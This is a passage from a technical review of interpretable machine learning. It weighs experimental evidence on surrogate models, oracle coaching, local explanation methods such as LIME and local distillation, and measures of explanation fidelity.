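The 68.89% figure also applies only to very small models of three kinds, none of them additive, although additive models are among the most accurate transparent ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 transparent methods on 216 datasets. For numerical outcomes, the best were explainable boosting machines, a version of GA2M, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. A black box would probably outperform these by less than it outperforms a tree with seven nodes.

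### The same algorithm with different labels

An older experiment avoids most of these problems. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, used CART to build both the surrogates and the directly trained trees, so, as they point out, any difference in accuracy must come from the labels.

One benchmark study used 27 public datasets and split each at random 50 times. For each split, it trained six models as black boxes: four ensembles of neural networks, a single network and a CART tree. It then fitted one tree to the true outcomes and a surrogate tree to each model's predictions. It called a dataset suitable for rule extraction if the surrogate was more accurate than the tree fitted to the true outcomes in over half of the comparisons. The study also repeated the whole procedure with the features recoded as binary.

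| Black boxes included | Suitable datasets, original features | Suitable datasets, recoded features |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best one in each round | 10 of 27 | 11 of 27 |
| All six | 6 of 27 | 7 of 27 |

Surrogates therefore failed to win on most datasets, even when they copied the best available black box.

However, the scoring was harsh on surrogates because it counted ties as failures. If a surrogate was ahead in 45% of comparisons, tied in 20% and behind in 35%, the dataset was classed as unsuitable. Ties must have been common on the smallest datasets, which had only 57 and 100 cases. When the "black box" was a CART tree, the surrogate probably reproduced it, producing another tie. In that case, with all six models included, a surrogate had to win more than 60% of the remaining comparisons for the dataset to qualify.

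The results are therefore consistent with a small average benefit, like the one Goethals and colleagues found, but hard to reconcile with a large one.

Löfström and Johansson also tried to predict which datasets suit rule extraction. It seemed to work best with many cases, many features and few classes, but this pattern is uncertain, because in one of the four versions of the experiment the predictions were less accurate than calling every dataset unsuitable. The pattern does not necessarily conflict with the theoretical result that surrogates help most when records are scarce. That result assumed that somebody else had built the black box from other data, whereas in these experiments the networks trained on small datasets had to learn from the same few cases as the trees.

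### Oracle coaching

An analyst often already has the cases that need predictions. A lender with 2,000 old loans and 500 waiting applicants knows the incomes and debts of all 500, but not whether they will repay. In oracle coaching, the lender trains a black box (the "oracle") on the old loans and uses it to label the 500 applicants. The lender then trains a readable model on the labeled applicants, usually together with the old loans, and uses that model to decide the 500 applications.

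Johansson and Niklasson's *Evolving decision trees using oracle guides*, a forerunner of the method, used 26 datasets to test seven ways of combining real records with an oracle's predictions. Trees trained on the real records alone were the least accurate, but only two of the combinations were significantly better.

*Oracle Coached Decision Trees and Lists* (Johansson, Sönströd and Löfström, 2010) reported a significant improvement on 26 datasets for every pairing of oracle and readable model tested. A larger study by Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2012) found the same on 30 datasets, using random forests and ensembles of neural networks as oracles and both trees and JRip rules as readable models. Combining the oracle's labels with the original records worked significantly better than using the oracle's labels alone.

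Training single trees with guidance from a random forest can improve them enough to match the forest's accuracy, as it did in *One Tree to Explain Them All* (Johansson, Sonstrod and Lofstrom, 2011).

These results cover only the cases that the oracle labelled. The method is legitimate because it never uses those cases' true outcomes, but the researchers train the tree on the same applicants they use to test it. A tree with a separate leaf for every applicant would match the forest's accuracy exactly without explaining anything. Johansson and colleagues report that most of their trees were compact, so this isn't what happened. But the tree may do worse on next month's applicants, and the lender would have to build a new one to keep the benefit.

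This limitation matters less for explaining decisions that a black box has already made. The lender has both models' predictions for all 500 applicants, so it can calculate exactly how often the tree agrees with the black box on them instead of estimating fidelity from a sample.

In their 2012 study, Johansson and colleagues also concluded that analysts can expect larger gains from improving the oracle than from copying it more closely. This is reasonable if the trees already match the oracle on most cases, since most of their errors are then errors the oracle also makes.

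A simpler variant doesn't need the new cases. *Accurate and interpretable regression trees using oracle coaching* (Johansson, Sonstrod and Konig, 2014) tests it on 32 datasets with numerical outcomes. Replacing the true values in the training set with the black box's predictions, or adding a second copy of the training set with those predictions as the outcomes, produced trees that were significantly more accurate, more compact or both.

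The same relabelling mostly failed in the 2005 experiment. One likely reason for the difference is the kind of outcome. Replacing numerical outcomes with a black box's predictions removes noise from almost every training case. With yes-or-no labels, relabelling changes only the cases that the black box gets wrong, and one that fits its training data closely gets very few wrong.

### Black boxes with outside information

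Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of black box. The best-known, TabPFN, is a large network pretrained on huge numbers of artificial datasets. It takes a new training set as input and predicts new cases directly. Because of its pretraining, it contains information that is not in the analyst's own records, and theory most favours a surrogate in this situation.

Even so, the benefit depends on which model does the copying. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) tested this on 16 medical datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Boosted trees trained to copy a foundation model kept about 99% of its AUC and outperformed boosted trees with default settings. Small neural networks kept only about 90% and did worse than networks trained without it. Neither kind of model is transparent, so the study is only indirect evidence about small trees and rule sets.

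*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) compares readable linear models with TabPFN. A single sparse linear model had a prediction error of 10.81, versus 5.25 for TabPFN. Linear models fitted separately around each case, with TabPFN as a guide, had an error of 5.59, which nearly closes the gap. But a collection of local models is far more flexible than one global model, so much of the improvement might remain without TabPFN's guidance.

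A network can also use what it has learned from other datasets to produce a decision tree directly, instead of having the tree copy a black box's predictions. Wang and Johansson (2026), in *MotherTree*, trained a network on artificial datasets to read a training set and output a finished tree. They tested it on 64 tasks, with trees at most five questions deep. With 100 training cases, its trees had an AUC about 0.07 higher than trees of the same form that an existing method had trained from scratch. Wang and Johansson describe the network's trees as competitive with trees distilled from TabPFN.

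### A surrogate that predicted worse

In Eshbaugh's insurance experiment, a linear surrogate trained to copy a black box predicted the true costs less accurately (R² = 0.67) than a linear model trained directly on those costs (R² = 0.78).

The projection identity predicts the direction of the gap, but it explains the size only if a straight line can represent 0.11 of the network's error of 0.13. That would leave 0.02 for all other error, and training should have corrected such a large linear error.

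The network's predictions would also have to vary unusually widely. The directly trained line leaves 22% of the variance in costs unexplained, and this is the nonlinear part. If the network's nonlinear error is only 0.02, its predictions must contain a nonlinear part equal to at least 11% of the variance in costs. But a line explains 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, so the nonlinear part is only 8% of that variance. These figures are consistent only if the predictions have about a third more variance than the actual costs. Predictions from a well-fitted network normally vary less than the outcomes because they leave out the noise.

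The surrogate was therefore probably not the best-fitting line for the network on the test data. It may have been fitted poorly, or the test set may have been unrepresentative. Eshbaugh gives no margin of error for this experiment, so the gap of 0.11 is an unreliable estimate of the accuracy lost by copying a network.

A surrogate can also predict better than its black box. Eshbaugh trained a network on houses from middle-income areas and tested it on the tenth with the highest incomes. The network's typical error there was 0.93, while its linear surrogate's was 0.84. On houses like those in the training data, the network had done better, with an error of 0.52 against 0.72. The surrogate probably did better in the high-income areas because it could not reproduce the network's more complicated, mistaken predictions outside the training range. A linear model trained directly on the data might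 have had the same advantage, but the published results do not include one for these areas.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, where ordinary trees do poorly. Each question in a soft tree uses the whole image. The tree multiplies every pixel by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

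$$p_i(x) = \sigma(x \cdot w_i + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ holds the weights for question $i$, $b_i$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for every digit, and the tree uses the leaf that the image is most likely to reach. Because the branching is gradual, Frosst and Hinton could adjust all the questions together instead of choosing them greedily.

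| Accuracy (percent) | Tree trained on true labels | Tree trained with a network's predictions | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 |
| Connect 4 outcomes | 78.63 | 80.60 | Not reported |
| Capital letters | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 |

Training the tree on the network's predictions improved its accuracy on all three tasks. This closed about half of the gap between the tree and the network on digits, but only a sixth on letters. The digit tree was trained on a mixture of the network's predictions and the true labels, so it is not a pure surrogate.

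Frosst and Hinton did not measure fidelity, but for the digits, the accuracies show which tree was more faithful to the network. The tree trained directly on the labels could have agreed with the network on at most 95.24% of test images, while the tree trained on the network's predictions must have agreed on at least 95.97%. For the letters, the possible ranges overlap, so the accuracies don't show which tree was more faithful.

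How readable these trees are is debatable. The explanation for one digit consists of eight patterns of weights, each with one weight per pixel. A person can view the patterns as pictures, and some are informative. One pattern near the bottom of a smaller tree detects the strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree for the game Connect 4, the first split separated games played near the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But eight such pictures are much harder to follow than eight questions about income and debt.

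### Formulas extracted from networks

Symbolic distillation uses a formula as the surrogate. A search program builds formulas from the input features and operations such as addition and multiplication, and keeps those that best reproduce a network's predictions.

Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, argue that extracting short formulas from neural networks often fails because the networks learn jagged functions that no short formula can follow. They therefore penalized sharp changes when training networks, then extracted formulas from them. Across 20 datasets, these formulas had an average R squared against the true outcomes 0.053 higher than formulas from ordinary networks. Three datasets improved by more than 0.2, which raised the average; the typical gain was about 0.03.

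Smoothing a network this way makes it less accurate. A moderate penalty reduced the network's R squared from 0.77 to 0.56 on a housing dataset and from 0.84 to 0.62 on a concrete strength dataset. This may not matter to someone who only wants a good formula and will discard the network. But the method cannot explain a black box that a bank already uses, because the formula describes a different, smoother network.

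The comparison with formulas trained directly on the data is less complete. Dhar and colleagues give R squared values for direct training on only the housing data (0.43) and the concrete data (0.10), and their table of results for distilled formulas covers 20 other datasets. They say that, with a stronger search program, formulas from smoothed networks beat direct training on the housing data. The low score on concrete may be partly due to the search running for only ten rounds.

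### Models with a readable final step

Some researchers instead make the last step of a black box transparent. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the final layer of a tabular foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of training outcomes. A lender could then see which past borrowers had the most weight in a decision. On 55 datasets, the modified models were about as accurate as existing ones. But an opaque network still determines which borrowers count as similar, so the result shows only that making the last step readable loses little accuracy.

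The company Guide Labs has applied a similar idea to language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Before it produces a word, it must express its internal state mostly as a sum of concepts. The score for each possible word $y$ then splits exactly into three parts:

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

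The first part comes from more than 33,000 named concepts that the researchers labelled in the training text. The second comes from concepts the model learned without names, and the third from a remainder that nobody has interpreted. $W_y$ holds the output weights for the word $y$.

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer reduces predictive performance by training small models with and without it, using the same data and a wide range of amounts of compute. They conclude that the reduction is small and constant across scales. This is the right kind of comparison, but the number of named concepts stayed the same at every size, so the layer made up about 89% of the smallest models and only 4% of Steerling-8B. As they acknowledge, this handicaps the smallest models and makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

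The full-size model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models from other developers ranged from 48.2% to 67.3% and averaged 57.8%. All six had used two to sixteen times as much computing power, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the concept layer. An ordinary model with the same size, data and training would have been a better comparison.

The clearest sign that interpretability can reduce accuracy is the uninterpreted remainder. Madsen and colleagues tried removing it so that every prediction would pass entirely through concepts, but the model's performance dropped so much that they kept the remainder. In the version they evaluated, concepts, including those without names, account for about 88% of the size of each word's score on average.

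## Experiments with surrogates for single cases and small regions

Most smooth functions look nearly straight at close range, so a line usually describes a black box better near one applicant than across all of them. Suppose a black box predicts $x^3 - x$ from a single feature $x$. To explain its prediction at $x = 0$, an analyst samples points evenly within a radius $r$ of 0 and fits a line to the black box's predictions, which gives a slope of $0.6r^2 - 1$.

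| Radius | Slope of the best line | Fidelity, R squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.99 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.64 |

The black box's slope at zero is −1. The line fitted to the narrowest region has a slope close to this. The slope of the line fitted to the widest region has the wrong sign, yet that line accounts for 64% of the variation in the predictions.

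A single linear model trained on the true outcomes has the same problem as the widest line. Even if the black box were perfectly accurate, a population spread evenly from −2 to 2 would give that model a slope of 1.40 for everyone.

An additive model could follow this curve, but it could not represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019), in *RL-LIM*, built an artificial example in which the outcome is $x_1 + 2x_2$ when $x_{10}$ is negative and $x_3 + 2x_4$ otherwise. The best global linear model is $0.5x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_3 + x_4$, which averages the two rules and describes neither group. An additive model does no better. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, call such averages "phantom populations". They also warn that a trend in the whole dataset can reverse within its subgroups.

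### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME looks for a simple model $g$ that matches the black box $f$ near one case $x$. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes its objective, which has two parts:

$$\min_g \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

The function $\pi_x$ gives each artificial case a weight that falls with its distance from $x$. $L$ is the weighted error of $g$ against the black box's predictions, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by limiting how many features $g$ may use. The weights usually follow a bell curve such as $\exp(-d^2/w^2)$, where $d$ is the distance and $w$ is a width that has to be chosen.

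The default width in the LIME software is three-quarters of the square root of the number of features. With nine features, this is 2.25, so under the formula above an artificial applicant one standard deviation from the real one has a weight of 0.82. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) instead used a width of 0.1, with 200 artificial cases for each explanation. If distance is again measured in standard deviations, the same applicant would have a weight of almost zero. As the table above shows, a change of this size can reverse the sign of an effect.

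LIME's neighbourhoods often seem to be too wide. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) tested LIME on two interlocking half-moons. LIME's surrogates matched the black box less closely near the case being explained than over a large area, because patterns in the whole dataset had influenced the fit. *SLISEMAP* (2022) found LIME's fidelity comparable to that of a single global model. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, and that random sampling can make repeated runs disagree.

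Yoon and colleagues tested whether LIME could recover the correct coefficients in their artificial example. Its error was above 1.6 everywhere, even far from the boundary between the two rules. If they measured error by ordinary Euclidean distance, the global average formula has an error of 1.58, so LIME did no better than a model that ignores the boundary. Only one of the 11 features determines which rule applies, and LIME's distance measure treats them all alike.

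Yoon and colleagues also compared LIME with a global ridge regression, a linear model with shrunken coefficients, trained on the true outcomes of three real datasets. LIME's local model for each test case predicted that case's outcome. The ranges below cover four black boxes. RL-LIM is their proposed method.

| Mean absolute error | Blog comments | Facebook comments | News popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
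| Black boxes | 4.89 to 5.20 | 18.36 to 30.09 | 2255 to 3378 |
| Global ridge regression | 8.42 | 24.64 | 2989 |
| LIME | 9.42 to 19.22 | 35.20 to 51.77 | 2289 to 9435 |
| RL-LIM | 4.97 to 5.29 | 20.23 to 24.84 | 2260 to 2958 |

LIME predicted worse than the global model in 11 of 12 comparisons. These comparisons measured error against the true values, but in one of them, with a random forest on the blog data, the errors also show which model was more faithful to the forest. The global model, a directly trained ridge regression, was closer to it than LIME, which fits a separate surrogate around every case. The average distance between two models' predictions is at least the difference between their errors and at most the sum. LIME's predictions must therefore differ from the forest's by at least 14.0 on average, while the ridge regression's can differ by at most 13.6.

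Yoon and colleagues may not have tuned LIME as carefully as their own method, and a narrower neighbourhood might have helped. But their results show that fitting a model locally doesn't guarantee high fidelity.

RL-LIM uses real training cases as neighbours instead of artificial ones. It trains a neural network to choose them, and rewards the network when the resulting local model agrees with the black box. The local models' R squared against the black boxes ranged from 0.43 to 0.98 on these datasets. A reader can follow each local model's coefficients, but the network that chooses the neighbours is itself a black box.

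Fidelity at the explained case alone is weak evidence for any local method, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point and most have the wrong slope. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses a stricter test that compares the surrogate with the black box on 50,000 artificial cases within a fixed radius.

### Coverage

Poyiadzi and colleagues tested how fidelity changes with coverage, the size of the region a surrogate is meant to describe. They trained a neural network on the half-moons data and drew circles of different sizes around one case. They sampled 2,000 points evenly within each circle and fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels. As the circle shrank, the surrogate matched the network better, and the coefficient of one feature changed from positive to negative. Both the fidelity and the coefficients were nearly stable at the two smallest sizes shown.

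To measure how much of this was due to random sampling, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on only 200 points. As the radius grew, fidelity generally fell and the surrogates varied slightly more. On data arranged in circles, decision trees with no size limit became simpler as the region shrank. Sparse logistic regressions on a diabetes dataset also needed fewer features in smaller regions, with no loss of fidelity.

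Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend examining a range of radii instead of searching for one correct neighbourhood, which seems sensible. If an applicant's debt raises her predicted risk at every radius, the explanation probably doesn't depend on an arbitrary setting. If debt raises the risk at some radii and lowers it at others, she should know how far from her case each explanation applies. However, the experiments are small and include no directly trained models for comparison.

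### Trees with a model in each region

A model-based tree divides the inputs into regions and fits a separate linear or additive model in each. It gives a global description but allows effects to vary between regions. *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents one such method, SLIM, designed specifically to explain black boxes.

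SLIM first fits one additive model to all of the black box's predictions. It then tries splitting the cases at many values of each feature, fits an additive model on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest total error. It repeats this within each region until further splits reduce the error too little. With 100 features and 50 possible cut-offs for each, choosing a single split requires fitting 10,000 models, so SLIM saves time by reusing sums calculated in advance. If the additive curves are flexible enough, any remaining error must come from interactions between features, and the splits show where those interactions are.

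In a simulation with 100,000 cases, a tree with 32 regions had an R squared of 0.992 against a boosted-tree model. Pruning it to 12 regions reduced this only to 0.985.

Hu and colleagues write that the same kind of tree predicts less well when trained on the original outcomes, because noise makes its splits less stable. The formula for sampling noise in the theory section suggests that noise adds little error directly. With twelve regions of about 150 coefficients each and roughly 67,000 training cases, it would add about 0.007 to the mean squared error, while the pruned surrogate's error relative to the truth is already about 0.105. Noise could also lead the algorithm to choose worse splits, which the formula doesn't account for.

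Herbinger and colleagues compared SLIM with three other model-based trees, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, which use statistical tests to choose a feature before looking for a cut-off. They trained each tree on a black box's predictions for 1,000 simulated cases and repeated every experiment 100 times.

One simulated outcome was $x_1 + 4x_2 + 3x_2x_3$ plus noise. The effect of $x_2$ changes gradually with $x_3$, so no finite number of linear regions reproduces it exactly. A single additive model can explain 85% of the formula's variance. Splitting at $x_3 = 0$ raises that to 96.25%, and each further halving of the regions cuts the unexplained part to a quarter. The reported fidelity closely matches this calculation, with an R squared of about 0.963 for two regions and 0.999 for nearly 16 when the black box was a correctly specified linear model. Since noise was only about 1% of the variance, trees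 trained directly on the outcomes should have done almost as well.

A second outcome had abrupt subgroup differences that four linear regions could describe exactly. With a boosted-tree black box, SLIM and GUIDE always found four regions under the least strict stopping rule. MOB and CTree tended to split on a different feature, used more regions and matched the black box less closely.

In a third simulation, which mixed gradual and abrupt interactions, MOB and CTree were more stable on average than the other two methods for trees of equal size. Herbinger and colleagues measured stability as the share of pairs of cases that two trees either both group together or both separate. The size of SLIM's trees could also vary greatly, from 2 to 14 regions depending on the sample, with one stopping rule on the first outcome.

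Model-based trees also do well on real data. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of explaining random forests, and SLIM matched the forest most closely on 23 of 28 datasets with numerical outcomes. They measured SLIM's complexity by the number of splits, which makes it look simpler than it is. A tree with ten regions and ten features may have only nine splits but 100 slopes.

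The directly trained tree in that study predicts a constant in each region, which makes comparing it with SLIM unfair. Another of the surrogates allows a fair comparison, because it used the same algorithm and settings as the tree but learned from the forest's predictions. On 39 real classification datasets, this surrogate had the third-best average rank for fidelity, ahead of the directly trained tree. In a noisy simulation of digit recognition, however, the directly trained tree matched the forest better than any surrogate did. Ranks don't show how large these differences were.

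inTrees has the best average fidelity on the classification datasets. It takes candidate rules from the forest's branches, but uses the true outcomes to select rules and assign their predictions. Access to a black box's structure can therefore help even when an explanation is not fitted to the black box's predictions.

### Local distillation

In *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation*, linear models came close to TabPFN's accuracy in predicting the fuel economy of cars. The method fits a new lasso, a kind of sparse linear model, for each car.

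The method first compares the cross-validated errors of a single global lasso and the black box. If the ratio $\mu$ of the lasso's error to the black box's is 1 or less, the method uses the global lasso for every case. Here the errors were 12.81 and 6.31, so $\mu$ was 2.03.

Otherwise, it gives each training case a weight according to how similar the black box's predictions are for that case and for the new case $x^*$:

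$$S_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(f(x_j)-f(x^*))^2}{\hat\sigma_f^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the black box's predictions for the training cases. A car whose predicted fuel economy is one standard deviation from that of the car being explained gets 37% of the weight of a car with the same prediction. For each training case, the method uses a prediction made without that case's own outcome, and it scales the weights to add up to 1.

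The method then fits a lasso to the true outcomes $y_j$ and adds the black box's prediction for the new case as one artificial outcome:

$$\min_\beta \; \sum_j S_j(y_j-x_j^\top\beta)^2 + \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}}\big(f(x^*)-x^{*\top}\beta\big)^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is $1/\sum_j S_j^2$. Its median was 141 out of 235 training cars, so most of these models were not very local. At that median, the black box's prediction receives about a seventh of the total weight, the same as 40 average training cars combined.

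The local model is therefore partly a surrogate and partly a directly trained model. Its mean squared error is 5.59, compared with 5.25 for TabPFN and 10.81 for the global lasso. The artificial outcome probably brings the local model closer to TabPFN than the global lasso is, but these errors measure accuracy and do not prove this on their own.

With TabPFN as the black box, local distillation was more accurate than the global lasso on all 17 benchmark datasets and recovered a median of 94% of TabPFN's advantage.

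This method gives the reader no common rule, because each of the 157 test cars has its own model. Nobody can use these models to make a prediction for a new car without running TabPFN again to find its neighbours. A lender using this method could give each applicant a short list of weights, but could not publish one formula that applied to everyone. Checking that the lender treated similar applicants consistently would also be harder.

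Grouping the local models restores some of the overview. The fuel-economy models formed three clusters. The number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars, although the global lasso ignored it. Individual models can be less reliable. In a study of gene expression, the median local model used 94 genes, but typically only 15 of them remained in more than 90% of refits with small random disturbances.

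Choosing neighbours by their predictions can also hide differences, because two cases may have the same prediction for different reasons. In a simulation with three relevant features, the average correlation between local coefficients and their true values was 0.63 to 0.79 for two of the features, but 0.14 to 0.34 for the third. The third feature's effect depended on a difference between the other two that barely showed in the predictions, so the method averaged over cases in which that effect was quite different.

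### Local models trained on true outcomes

A directly trained model can also be local. LOESS, a method from the 1980s, uses only true outcomes to fit a regression around each new case, giving nearby records more weight. Local linear forests do something similar but choose neighbours with a random forest. These methods are a fairer comparison for a local surrogate than a single linear model fitted to all the records.

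In theory, though, the surrogate's advantage in fidelity should often grow as the region shrinks. By the projection identity, this advantage equals the part of the black box's error that the transparent model can represent. Suppose the truth is $2x + x^2$ and the black box predicts $2x + 1.5x^2$. Over a range centred on zero, the best line for either has a slope of 2, so the surrogate has no advantage. Close to $x = 1$, the slope is 4 for the truth and 5 for the black box. A local surrogate would fit the black box's slope of 5, while a local model trained on outcomes would fit a slope of 4.

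The directly trained model also has too little data. If ten features are independent and evenly distributed, only about one record in ten million falls within a given fifth of the range of every feature. A lender with a million records would probably have none in that region, while an analyst with access to the black box could query it on thousands of artificial applicants there. Local distillation avoids such empty regions because it weights records by predicted outcome, but it needs a black box to supply the predictions.

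The 17-dataset benchmark of local distillation included LOESS and local linear forests, and their accuracy varied more than that of local distillation. It also included a version of local distillation that used TabPFN to choose neighbours but otherwise learned only from true outcomes. Choosing neighbours this way improved accuracy, and adding TabPFN's prediction as an artificial outcome usually improved it further. All of these scores measure accuracy, so they do not show how closely a local model trained on true outcomes would match the black box. Comparing each model's predictions with TabPFN's in the same experiment could show this.

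## Tests of the measures used to compare explanations

The ranking of two explanations can depend on the score used to compare them, and researchers have many scores to choose from. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, keeps a catalogue of them. For surrogates alone, it lists the share of matching labels, squared error, correlation and several others.

R squared and correlation can lead to different conclusions. In the theory section's example of a black box with an exaggerated slope, the surrogate was the line $2.5x$ and the directly trained model was $2x$. R squared against the black box is 0.95 for the surrogate and 0.91 for the directly trained model, but the correlation is 0.97 for both, because correlation doesn't depend on how steep a line is. A study that used correlation would therefore miss the surrogate's advantage.

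Scores for other kinds of explanation, such as SHAP's lists of feature contributions, also conflict. *Position* (2026) describes a benchmark that combined 17 explanation methods with 20 measures and found that conflicts between the measures made the rankings unreliable. One reason is that nobody knows the correct contributions for a real black box. As *XAI-Units* (2025) points out, most measures can therefore compare methods only roughly and can't show how good any of them is.

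Selbæk and Hammer turn each explanation into predictions, which they can check against the black box. They also damage explanations on purpose, so that they know which version a measure should rank higher.

### Turning explanations into predictors

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, a reader should be able to predict the model's output from it. Selbæk and Hammer automate this. They express every explanation as one curve per feature, look up a person's value on each curve, and add the results to a constant:

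$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j)$$

Here $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, shifted to average zero. In the loan example, the black box's average prediction is 0.5. If the income curve adds 0.2 for applicant B and the debt curve adds 0.15, the rebuilt prediction is 0.85, close to the actual 0.9. The explanation's score is the R squared between rebuilt and actual predictions on unseen cases. Only the constant is fitted, so a high score has to come from the explanation itself.

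Partial dependence and ALE (accumulated local effects) already supply curves. ALE divides a feature's range into narrow bands. For people with incomes between 40 and 42, for example, it measures the average change in the prediction when their income moves from the bottom of the band to the top. It then adds up these average changes from one band to the next. Unlike partial dependence, ALE never gives anyone an income far from their own.

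SHAP and LIME explain one case at a time, so Selbæk and Hammer built a curve for each feature by sorting the cases into 20 bands, averaging the contributions within each band and joining the averages. Because LIME reports slopes rather than contributions, they first multiplied each slope by the distance between the person's value and the average value.

### Why the order depends on the data

Selbæk and Hammer proved that summed partial dependence curves are the best additive summary of a model when its features are independent. This follows from splitting the model's predictions into a constant, an effect for each single feature, and interactions. With independent features, the interactions average to zero at every value of any one feature, so no single-feature curve can capture them. Dropping them leaves the closest additive model, and the remaining effects are the partial dependence curves.

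This fails when features are correlated. Suppose a black box predicts $x_1 x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the $R^2$ of three additive descriptions, calculated with unlimited data.

| Correlation between the features | Partial dependence | SHAP curves | Best possible curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
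| 0.8 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a strong positive correlation, they are usually both high or both low, so their product is large at both extremes. A U-shaped curve for each feature captures much of this pattern. Partial dependence pairs each value of $x_1$ with every $x_2$ in the data, both positive and negative, and the results cancel to a flat line. SHAP's contributions are calculated for real cases, where the two values are still correlated, so averaging them produces the U shape.

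### The fidelity scores

The experiments used 13 real datasets, with 270 to 8,192 cases each, on subjects such as spam, wine quality and the strength of concrete. Selbæk and Hammer added nine artificial designs with controlled correlations and interactions. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on each. These are the average R squared values against the black boxes on the real datasets.

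| Explanation | Curves added as they are | One fitted weight per curve |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. On the five artificial designs with independent features, partial dependence won every time, though only by 0.005 on average. The theory predicts both results. The difference between ALE and partial dependence on the real data could easily be due to chance.

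The average for partial dependence probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Selbæk and Hammer left out one real dataset because partial dependence described a support vector machine so badly there that the result dominated the averages.

In the second column, a fitted weight stretches or flattens each curve. This cuts SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of the lead came from the size of the effects, not the shape of the curves. LIME gains the most because its method shrinks slopes towards zero. Someone who only wants to know whether risk rises with debt would lose little by using LIME's curves, but the curves would mislead someone who wants to know how much it rises.

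As a control, Selbæk and Hammer also built curves without an explanation method, by averaging the black box's predictions within each band. With fitted weights, these curves scored 0.781. They write in the introduction that the control did worse than every explanation method, but LIME scored lower, at 0.762. On these datasets, LIME's curves described the black boxes less well than simple averages of their predictions did.

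### Two readings of the accuracy table

Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictions against the true outcomes and included models trained directly on those outcomes. The AUC figures apply to the eight real datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four) | 0.917 |
| Additive spline model, trained on outcomes | 0.900 |
| SHAP curves | 0.895 |
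| Partial dependence curves | 0.890 |
| Linear model, trained on outcomes | 0.883 |
| ALE curves | 0.870 |
| LIME curves | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think this counts somewhat against Rudin's argument. The black box predicts better than the additive model, and the SHAP curves contain almost as much information about the outcome as the additive model does. An organisation could therefore keep the more accurate model and lose little by explaining it afterwards.

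The same figures also support Rudin's position. An additive model that never used the black box predicts the outcomes at least as well as any of the explanations, so someone who wants to understand the outcomes gains nothing from explaining a black box. The reason to keep the black box is its extra 0.017 of AUC, which probably comes from interactions. None of these curves can show interactions, so they explain only the part of the model that a transparent model could have replaced.

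Selbæk and Hammer support their reading by arguing that feature dependence lowers the R squared of partial dependence by only 1% to 2% at typical correlations. That estimate comes from artificial data with a correlation of 0.3. On their real datasets, fitting the weights raised the R squared of partial dependence from 0.702 to 0.805, or about 15%. A few difficult datasets may account for much of this increase, but the loss on real data is clearly not always small.

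Neither reading shows which approach explains the black box better, because the paper doesn't report how closely the spline model matches the black boxes. AUC doesn't measure that match, since two models with the same AUC can rank the cases within each group quite differently. Measuring it would take little extra work, because Selbæk and Hammer have released their code and had already trained both models on every split.

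### Damaging explanations on purpose

To test the measures, Selbæk and Hammer added increasing amounts of random noise to each explanation's curves and also made a version with shuffled values. If an income curve adds 0.3 at an income of 20, nothing at 40 and −0.3 at 60, shuffling might attach the −0.3 to the lowest income, so the effects are as large as before but no longer match the right incomes. Predictions rebuilt from shuffled curves were worse than predicting the average for everyone, with an R squared of −0.416 for SHAP and −0.654 for partial dependence.

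They then calculated six measures for the intact and damaged versions:

- R squared of the rebuilt predictions, their own measure.
- Faithfulness correlation, which replaces random groups of features with their averages and checks whether the prediction changes most for the groups with the largest contributions.
- Infidelity, which makes small random changes to a case and compares the actual change in the prediction with the change the explanation implies.
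- Max-sensitivity, which is how much the explanation changes when the case changes slightly.
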